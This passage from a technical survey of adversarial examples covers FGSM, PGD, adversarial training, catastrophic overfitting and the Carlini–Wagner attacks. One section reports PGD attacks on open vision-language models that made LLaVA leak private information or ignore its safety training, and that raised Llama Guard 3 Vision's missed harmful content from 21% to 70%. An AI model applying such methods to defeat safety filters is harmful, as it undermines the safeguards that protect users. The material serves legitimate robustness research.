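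Robustness doesn't seem to come from longer linear stretches, either. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks much less sensitive, but it didn't make them linear over a longer distance. With l2 training budgets from 0.03 to 5, the linear prediction failed at 0.20 to 0.23 of a brightness step, close to the figure for ordinary training.

For networks with random weights, the linear explanation can be turned into a proof. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider untrained convolutional networks that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. Their argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

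- The output at x is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

An attacker who keeps following the gradient for that distance therefore always has a slope of at least 2C/3, and changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. That is more than a, so the sign flips. A single gradient step also succeeds with a probability of at least 95%, though this takes more work to prove. For typical inputs, the step's l2 length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks. This one requires smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and limits on how the layers' widths change.

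The proof is hard to extend to trained networks, because training destroys much of the linearity it relies on. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the gradient's prediction held for changes of up to 13.2 brightness steps in an untrained ConvNeXt-T, but only up to 0.12 after training. The limit fell from 6.9 to 0.16 for a vision transformer, but only from 0.26 to 0.15 for ResNet-50.

### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

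Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. They proposed that networks trained on the same task learn to resemble the same linear classifier, so they have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial directions. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the proposal, but even the RBF network agreed far more often than the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The researchers accepted that similar linear weights explain only part of transfer.

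Goodfellow et al. also tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging the networks' outputs should remove. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when FGSM targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when the attack used the gradient of only one member.

### Tilted boundaries and fragile features

If linearity isn't enough to explain adversarial examples, we also need to know why classifiers give weight to directions that people ignore. Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the training images barely vary in some directions, so a boundary can tilt a long way towards one of them and still classify almost every real image as before. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the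 data, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a point one unit along the first direction.

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. On the 3s and 7s, they varied the regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every detail of its training data. With strong regularisation, the classifier's weights pointed within about 4° of the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83°, and the perturbations became small and noise-like, as they are for deep networks on photographs. Test error was lowest between these extremes, so tilting beyond that point did not improve accuracy. They suggest that a non-linear version of this effect occurs in deep networks, but they did not test this.

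In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue almost the opposite, that networks use these directions because they also help on new images. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function f of the image x a useful feature if y·f(x) is positive on average. The feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image, and non-robust otherwise.

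Their experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

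If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It did much better:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animals would get the test images wrong. In the random version, faint traces of visible features could help the network a little, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found this contribution to be small.

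The result counts against overfitting as the main cause of adversarial examples, because patterns that fit only the training images would not help on new ones. It also offers a different explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is that the networks learn the same fragile features. When the researchers trained five architectures on the relabelled images, those that scored best on the ordinary test set also tended to be fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

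Boundary tilting is compatible with useful features, as a small example shows. Suppose two classes have averages of ±1 with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 in another. The most accurate linear classifier weights each direction by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical image at (1, 0.1) scores 1 + 4 = 5, and moving it by 0.125 in the second direction reduces the score to zero. The boundary is steeply tilted towards the direction with little variance, and this tilt is optimal if only accuracy on ordinary images matters.

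Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the features themselves are useful, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

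### Explanations from inside the network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain adversarial examples by small effects that add up across a network's internal features, rather than across pixels. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Normally few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can weakly activate many features whose overlaps add up to a large false signal in another feature.

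In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, vulnerability mostly rose with the amount of superposition, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, a real network, is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in it. Gorton and Lewis instead measured how well a second network could break ResNet18's activations down into separate features. The second network did better on robust versions of ResNet18, as would be expected if they had less superposition.

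Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, that the wrong classes fill most of the input space, has similar support. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, far more than natural images have. But this is a correlation, and the lower dimension could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. These explanations overlap more than they conflict, and none is generally accepted yet.

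### The first cheap adversarial training

FGSM was fast enough to use inside the training loop, which L-BFGS was not. For logistic regression, the worst case even has a formula. The best attack lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights, so training against it means minimising:

- ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles l1 weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, but here the penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an example with enough margin. For networks there is no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues computed fresh FGSM examples at each step and gave them the same weight as the ordinary images:

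- ½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)), y)

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Adversarial training also lowered a larger network's test error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples gave little protection against FGSM. The researchers trained one network with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. The networks' error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, about the same as with no defence. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the networks rarely saw a harder example than the original during training.

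The 17.9% error rate probably understated how vulnerable the newly trained network was. Adversarial images made for the original network caused 19.6% errors on the new one, more than images made with the new network's own gradient. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so FGSM was evidently missing some adversarial examples. Attacks that repeat the gradient step later defeated networks trained with FGSM.

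## Projected gradient descent inside a fixed budget

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses the whole budget in that direction. If the loss curves along the way, that direction can become a poor one well before the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, which takes more computation but usually finds a higher loss within the same budget. (The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative loss.) PGD became the standard white-box attack and the usual source of examples for adversarial training.

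### Why one step falls short

In a hypothetical image with only two pixels, changing them by u and v brightness steps changes the loss by 2u + v − uv/2, in arbitrary units. At the original image the slopes are 2 and 1, so FGSM brightens both pixels. With an l-infinity budget of 8, it reaches (8, 8), where the loss is 8 lower than at the start. The slope for the second pixel is 1 − u/2, so brightening that pixel lowers the loss once the first has risen by more than 2. The highest loss within the budget is at (8, −8), where it is 40 higher than at the start.

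Real networks show a similar gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 3.5% under an attack with 20 smaller steps. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) attributes such gaps to the strong curvature of the loss around images. Adversarial training flattens the loss, so a one-step attack then works nearly as well as a multi-step one.

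This can be consistent with Szymkowiak and colleagues' finding that adversarial training did not make the gradient accurate over a longer distance. They measured the gradient's error relative to the size of the change. If all of a network's responses shrink by the same factor, its curvature falls but the relative error stays the same.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a study of printed and photographed adversarial images, repeated the FGSM step and called the result the basic iterative method:

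- x₀ = x
- xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y)))

Here α is the size of each step. The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. The researchers set α to one brightness step and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. That is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget even if one step goes in the opposite direction.

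The experiments used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the Inception v3 network. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, and larger budgets added little until the noise began to destroy the picture. The iterative method was the stronger attack at budgets below about 48 brightness steps.

A targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, lowered accuracy far more. In a second study, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported accuracies for an ordinary Inception v3 at ε = 8. Accuracy was 27.2% after a single step towards the least likely class, 26.4% after the untargeted iterative method, and 1.8% after repeated steps towards the least likely class. Iteration therefore made the targeted attack much stronger but apparently did very little for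 the untargeted one.

### Start, step, project, repeat

Mądry and colleagues used the same loop but began it at a random point. Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with a return to the allowed region in 2013, so the ingredients were not new. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move δ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
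4. If δ has left the budget, project it, meaning move it to the nearest point inside. Then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

The norm determines both the step and the projection:

| | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | δ + α · sign(g) | δ + α · g/‖g‖₂ |
| Projection | clip each δᵢ to between −ε and ε | if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |

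Each step is the one that would most increase a linear loss, with α in place of ε. Because the formulas discard the gradient's length, a step covers the same distance whether the loss is steep or nearly flat, which makes α easier to choose. In the l2 version, the final clipping to the pixel range never moves a pixel value farther from its original, so δ stays within the budget.

The two-pixel image shows the difference. Both runs below take steps of size 3 and start at the original image, which makes them easy to compare with FGSM. The l-infinity budget is 8 and the l2 budget is 7.

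| Step | l-infinity position | Change in loss | l2 position | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | 4.5 | (2.7, 1.3) | 4.9 |
| 2 | (6, 0) | 12 | (5.6, 0.6) | 10.1 |
| 3 | (9, −3), clipped to (8, −3) | 25 | (7.7, −1.6), rescaled to (6.9, −1.4) | 17.1 |

Like FGSM, the first step wrongly brightens the second pixel. By the second step, the slope for that pixel has changed sign, so the attack starts to darken it. Two further l-infinity steps reach the best point, (8, −8). A single l2 step of length 7 would have raised the loss by only 5.9. Clipping changes only the pixel that exceeds the limit, whereas rescaling shrinks the changes to both pixels.

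### Step size, steps and restarts

If the steps are too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the budget. A random start can also put a value on the wrong side, and moving it from −ε to ε takes a total distance of 2ε. Steps that are too large lose precision, because an l-infinity step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge or the other. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly uses steps of 0.15ε and takes 20 of them in white-box attacks, for a total reach of 3ε. Later variants adjust the step size automatically, as Auto-PGD does, or add momentum, which mainly helps adversarial examples transfer.

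Even a well-tuned run can end on a lower peak. The toy loss has a second peak at (−8, 8), where it has risen by only 24. A run that starts at (−6, 5) steps to (−9, 8), clips to (−8, 8) and stays there. The remedy is to restart from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss. An image then counts towards robust accuracy only if every run fails to make the model misclassify it.

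How much restarts help depends on the network. In 2017, Mądry's group set up *mnist challenge*, a public contest to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network. One run of 100 steps reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. Fifty restarts of 100 steps need 5,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that ten restarts lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network only from 43.46% to 43.43%.

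### Networks that train on single steps

The extra computation for an iterated attack matters most in training, where the attack has to run on every image in every pass. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore trained Inception v3 on single-step examples that targeted the least likely class. At ε = 8, this raised accuracy under the same attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the 77.6% on unaltered images. But accuracy under the iterated version of the attack was 3.0%, barely above the undefended network's 1.8%.

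The same study describes an effect called label leaking, in which a network trained on ordinary FGSM examples can classify FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation's pattern. But label leaking can't fully explain the failure, because the least-likely-class attack does not use the correct label.

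In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) offer a more general explanation. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step examples in two ways, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. The network can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces weak examples.

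Their measurements on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fit the second way. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished. Adversarial images made on a different, undefended network fooled the trained one 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images made with its own gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a smaller gap of the same kind on MNIST. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to attacks although adversarial examples still exist. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient avoided much of the masking.

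Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. They note that single-step training can work at smaller budgets, where the loss is close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that small changes to FGSM training could prevent the collapse. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

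| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | ε | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point | ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Wong and colleagues argue that single-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but seven-step PGD training on Wong's faster schedule reached 50.7%. The single-step method's main advantage was speed, since it reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with about 17 for PGD training.

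Wong and colleagues gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the failure in the first and last rows, in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which this happened around the thirteenth pass through the data. Accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time on both training and test images, because the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. Stopping training as soon as PGD accuracy drops saves part of the robustness, and gave Wong and colleagues 38.9% robust accuracy with the first row's settings.

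Both failing settings, a step of ε from the original image and a step of 2ε from any starting point, produce almost only changes of exactly ε or −ε. The network rarely trains on the values in between, and Wong and colleagues suggest that it therefore learns to resist only changes at the corners of the budget. A random start with a moderate step also produces the values in between.

This can't be the full explanation, because *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that training with a random start can also collapse, within a single pass through the data. One remedy adds a penalty that keeps gradients aligned around each image, but it can take as long as multi-step training. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately triggered the collapse by adding features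 to the training images that help with classification but cannot provide robustness on their own, which shows that the data matter as well as the attack. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found that some of the network's channels come to specialise in recognising the perturbation, while the channels that respond to the picture weaken. They also produced the collapse with multi-step attacks, so extra steps don't always prevent it.

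### The claim that PGD is universal

Mądry and colleagues wanted training to protect against all attacks within a budget, and not only the one it used. They wrote the goal as a single problem:

- minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack performs the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization. If the maximum inner loss for an image is small, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. FGSM training replaces the inner loss with a linear approximation.

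Training on this objective requires the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights, but the worst perturbation also changes with the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem allows one to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. Stepping against that gradient then reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only a local maximum. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

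This approach depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget. Yet the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

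They reasoned that if 100,000 runs find nothing much better, then much higher peaks are probably too isolated for any gradient-based ("first-order") attack to find. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist all first-order attacks, and nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, though they presented the central step as a conjecture.

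That step is the weak part of the argument because all 100,000 runs used the same loss and update rule, so they could all miss adversarial examples that a different objective would find. Similar losses also don't imply the same prediction, because the model can classify an image near the decision boundary correctly after one run and misclassify it after the next.

The researchers' own results show how much this mattered for their PGD-trained networks:

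| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, weakest version | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On MNIST, increasing the number of restarts of the 100-step attack from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. This means that for about one test image in forty, a later run succeeded after the first had failed.

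The 89% and 46% were records in 2017. Networks ranked seventh to eleventh on RobustBench now have 66.6% to 68.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, measured with stronger attacks.

### How the claim has held up

The *mnist challenge* leaderboard tests PGD directly, because anyone could try to beat it on the same network. By 2021 the best attack had reduced accuracy to 88.00%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts, a difference of 162 of the 10,000 test digits. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 88.25%. So PGD was not the strongest attack even among those with access to gradients, but nobody found a large weakness that it had missed. A single run of PGD would have overstated the network's robustness by 4.5 percentage points.

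MNIST may have been unusually awkward for PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of a robust MNIST network had reduced to three filters that discard any pixel value below a threshold. A change that stays below the threshold has no effect on the output, so the gradient can't indicate whether a larger change would. This probably helps explain why the starting point mattered so much on MNIST and hardly at all on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues add that turning each MNIST pixel black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, which makes the 89% a poor guide to harder datasets.

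PGD also came close to the strongest possible attack when checked by mathematical proof. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on PGD examples and used an exact solver to look for any successful perturbation up to ε = 0.1. The solver proved that 96.7% of test images had none, while accuracy under PGD was 97.66%, so no attack within that limit could have lowered PGD's figure by more than about one point. The same check was too slow at ε = 0.3 and for networks on larger datasets.

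Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asks whether the path that PGD takes reveals how robust a network is. The experiments used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey pictures of clothes. They compared three training methods under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
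| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule also recorded every step of a single run on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. For the two adversarially trained networks, the average loss followed similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, since the networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only about 2 points, so one would expect similar curves. The comparison does show that the loss at one budget does little to predict robustness at a larger one.

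The result on gradient directions is more convincing. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The more robust network had less consistent gradients, so consistent gradients are not a sign of either weakness or strength. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks best, which is unsurprising because that number is nearly a measure of robust accuracy. The study used only PGD, so its results don't show whether a different attack would have found more adversarial examples.

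On this evidence, PGD with enough steps and restarts comes close to the best known attacks on networks trained against it, at the budget used in training. Calling it "universal" was too strong. The later revision of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* keeps that word, but its list of contributions changes the description of PGD from an "optimal" first-order adversary to a "reliable" one.

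### PGD against open vision-language models

PGD needs only a loss and its gradient, so it also works on models that generate text. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. The attacker leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the pixels to make either the correct answer less likely or a chosen text more likely. Anyone can compute the necessary gradients for a model with downloadable weights.

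Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with untargeted projected gradient descent under an l-infinity limit. They used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard dataset, and increased the number of steps with the budget, from 5 at 2/255 to 30 at 255/255.

| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Drop in points | Llama accuracy | Drop in points |
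|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

(The last Llama drop is relative to 41.6%, the accuracy on unaltered images in that run.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell less at large budgets. The evidence for this is thin, because Llama started at only 42.8% accuracy, and a model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose. As a share of its starting accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for Llama, and the researchers suspect that their own prompts or image processing caused the gap.

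The attack also seems to have been weak. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so a good attack should do at least as much damage with the larger budget, but Llama's accuracy went up. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points explains some of the increase. Mądry and colleagues had pointed out that any budget above half the pixel range lets the attacker turn the picture plain grey. At 255/255 the attacker can replace it with anything, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may not have needed the picture, and the lenient scoring accepted any reply that contained a correct answer or was contained in one.

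Earlier white-box attacks that Fox and colleagues summarise had stronger effects, sometimes with smaller budgets. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein changed pixels by as little as 1/255 and gained full control over the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model. The same year, Bailey and colleagues used targeted attacks based on PGD, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255, to make a version of LLaVA write exact strings, leak private information, ignore its safety training or state false facts. Each type of attack could succeed more than 80% of the time. In Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens pictures and replies for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it missed from 21% to 70%. The drops of 7 to 11 points that Fox and colleagues measured for LLaVA at small budgets are therefore better read as the minimum damage such attacks can do than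 as an estimate of how robust such models are.

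## The Carlini–Wagner attacks and the choice of objective

When an attack fails against a defended network, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner argued that existing attacks could fool undefended networks but were too weak to test a defence. They went back to searching for the smallest perturbation, using the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues but replacing most of its parts. Their most influential change was to measure how close the attack is to success using the difference between two logits, called the margin, instead of cross-entropy.

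### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss in the penalty method with a general function f, the objective, which should be positive while the network is right and zero or negative once it is wrong. The attack then solves:

- minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ in [0, 1]^d

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. Below, p_y and Z_y are the probability and logit of the correct class, and p_j and Z_j are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. The notation (e)⁺ means e if e is positive and 0 otherwise, and soft(e) is log(1 + exp(e)) − log 2, a smooth function similar to (e)⁺. The results cover 1,000 random instances and come from the first version of the paper.

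| Objective | Formula | Mean l2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − loss | 2.03 | 100% |
| Probability margin | (p_y − p_j)⁺ | 1.34 | 78% |
| Smooth probability margin | soft(p_y − p_j) | 1.33 | 53% |
| Probability above one half | (p_y − 0.5)⁺ | 1.58 | 73% |
| Log of the remaining probability | −log(2 − 2p_y) | 1.11 | 100% |
| Logit margin | (Z_y − Z_j)⁺ | 1.11 | 100% |
| Smooth logit margin | soft(Z_y − Z_j) | 1.13 | 100% |

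Carlini and Wagner write that the best and worst objectives differed in quality by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy was the worst. But the cross-entropy perturbations in this table are only 1.8 times as long as those from the logit margin, and about 1.25 to 1.3 times as long in the revised paper. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, while the three objectives that use probabilities without a logarithm failed in 22% to 47% of cases.

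The logit margin works well because its slope changes little on the way to the decision boundary, so one value of c suits the whole path. The attack keeps moving only while c times the slope of f is greater than 1, the rate at which the distance grows. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's lead starts at 10 logits and shrinks by 10 for each unit of distance. The slope of the margin is then 10 all the way to the boundary, so any c above 0.1 is enough.

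| Lead of the correct class | Slope of cross-entropy | c needed | Slope of logit margin | c needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (original image) | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 15 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Just above 0 (boundary) | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| −5 (misclassified) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |

With cross-entropy, the attack needs a constant c of about 2,200 to move away from the original image at all. At the decision boundary, that constant is 11,000 times too large, so the attack almost ignores distance. Cross-entropy can also rise without limit, so it keeps rewarding the attack for moving further into the wrong class. The logit margin stops rewarding the attack once the network misclassifies the image.

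The same reasoning explains why −log(2 − 2p_y) tied for first place even though it uses probabilities. In this example, its slope is 10p_y, which falls only from about 10 to 5 along the path.

The example assumes that logits change linearly with distance. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by moving in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example, and found a correlation of more than 0.9 between the position on the line and the target class's logit. This is a weak test of linearity, since even x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1. But the argument only requires logits to change much more evenly than probabilities do.

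With more than two classes, cross-entropy has another weakness. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can rise without any other class becoming more probable than the correct one. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the loss is 1.196, yet the network still classifies the picture correctly. In the second, the probability is higher (34.74%) and the loss is lower (1.057), but the network misclassifies the picture. An attack that kept the version with the higher loss would therefore keep the one that doesn't fool the network.

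*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a small classifier for which maximising cross-entropy fails to find an adversarial example even with a perfect search. Within an l2 budget of 0.8, the point with the highest cross-entropy is not an adversarial example, but another point at the same distance is, and maximising the margin finds it.

### The l2 attack in full

The final attack is targeted. For a chosen wrong class t, the objective is:

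- f(x′) = max( [highest Z_i(x′) among classes i ≠ t] − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The attack then minimises the following over a new variable w, which has one entry for each pixel value:

- ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Because tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, ½(tanh(w) + 1) is a valid pixel value between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, w = 0 gives a mid-grey of 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. L-BFGS had a built-in way to enforce these limits, but Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past gradients. Adam found equally good solutions almost ten times faster than plain gradient descent.

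Carlini and Wagner also tried two ways of clipping. Clipping the image after each step disrupts optimisers like Adam, because it changes the image without updating the optimiser's running averages of the gradients. Clipping only the copy that goes into f lets a pixel value drift far above 1, where its gradient is zero and the search can get stuck. For the logit margin, the choice of method made little difference, with mean distances of 1.11 for tanh, 1.27 for clipping the image and 1.16 for clipping the copy.

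Because c multiplies f here, the attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, which is usually the best value. In a test with the probability margin, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 1 and worked about equally well from 1 to 100. Above 100, it found adversarial examples farther from the original input. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

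The parameter κ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the input. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, f stops falling once the logit for class t equals the largest of the other logits. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the logit for t exceeds the others by at least 20. The resulting perturbation is longer but transfers better, for the same reason that lengthened perturbations transferred better in 2013. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

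Like PGD, the attack can restart from random points, chosen no further from the image than the closest adversarial example found so far. These restarts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

Finally, the attack rounds each pixel value to a whole brightness step. Rounding hardly affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but it can undo a perturbation that averages less than one step per value. If it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time to make the image adversarial again. Carlini and Wagner measure all their reported success rates after rounding.

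### Why the l-infinity norm needs a different penalty

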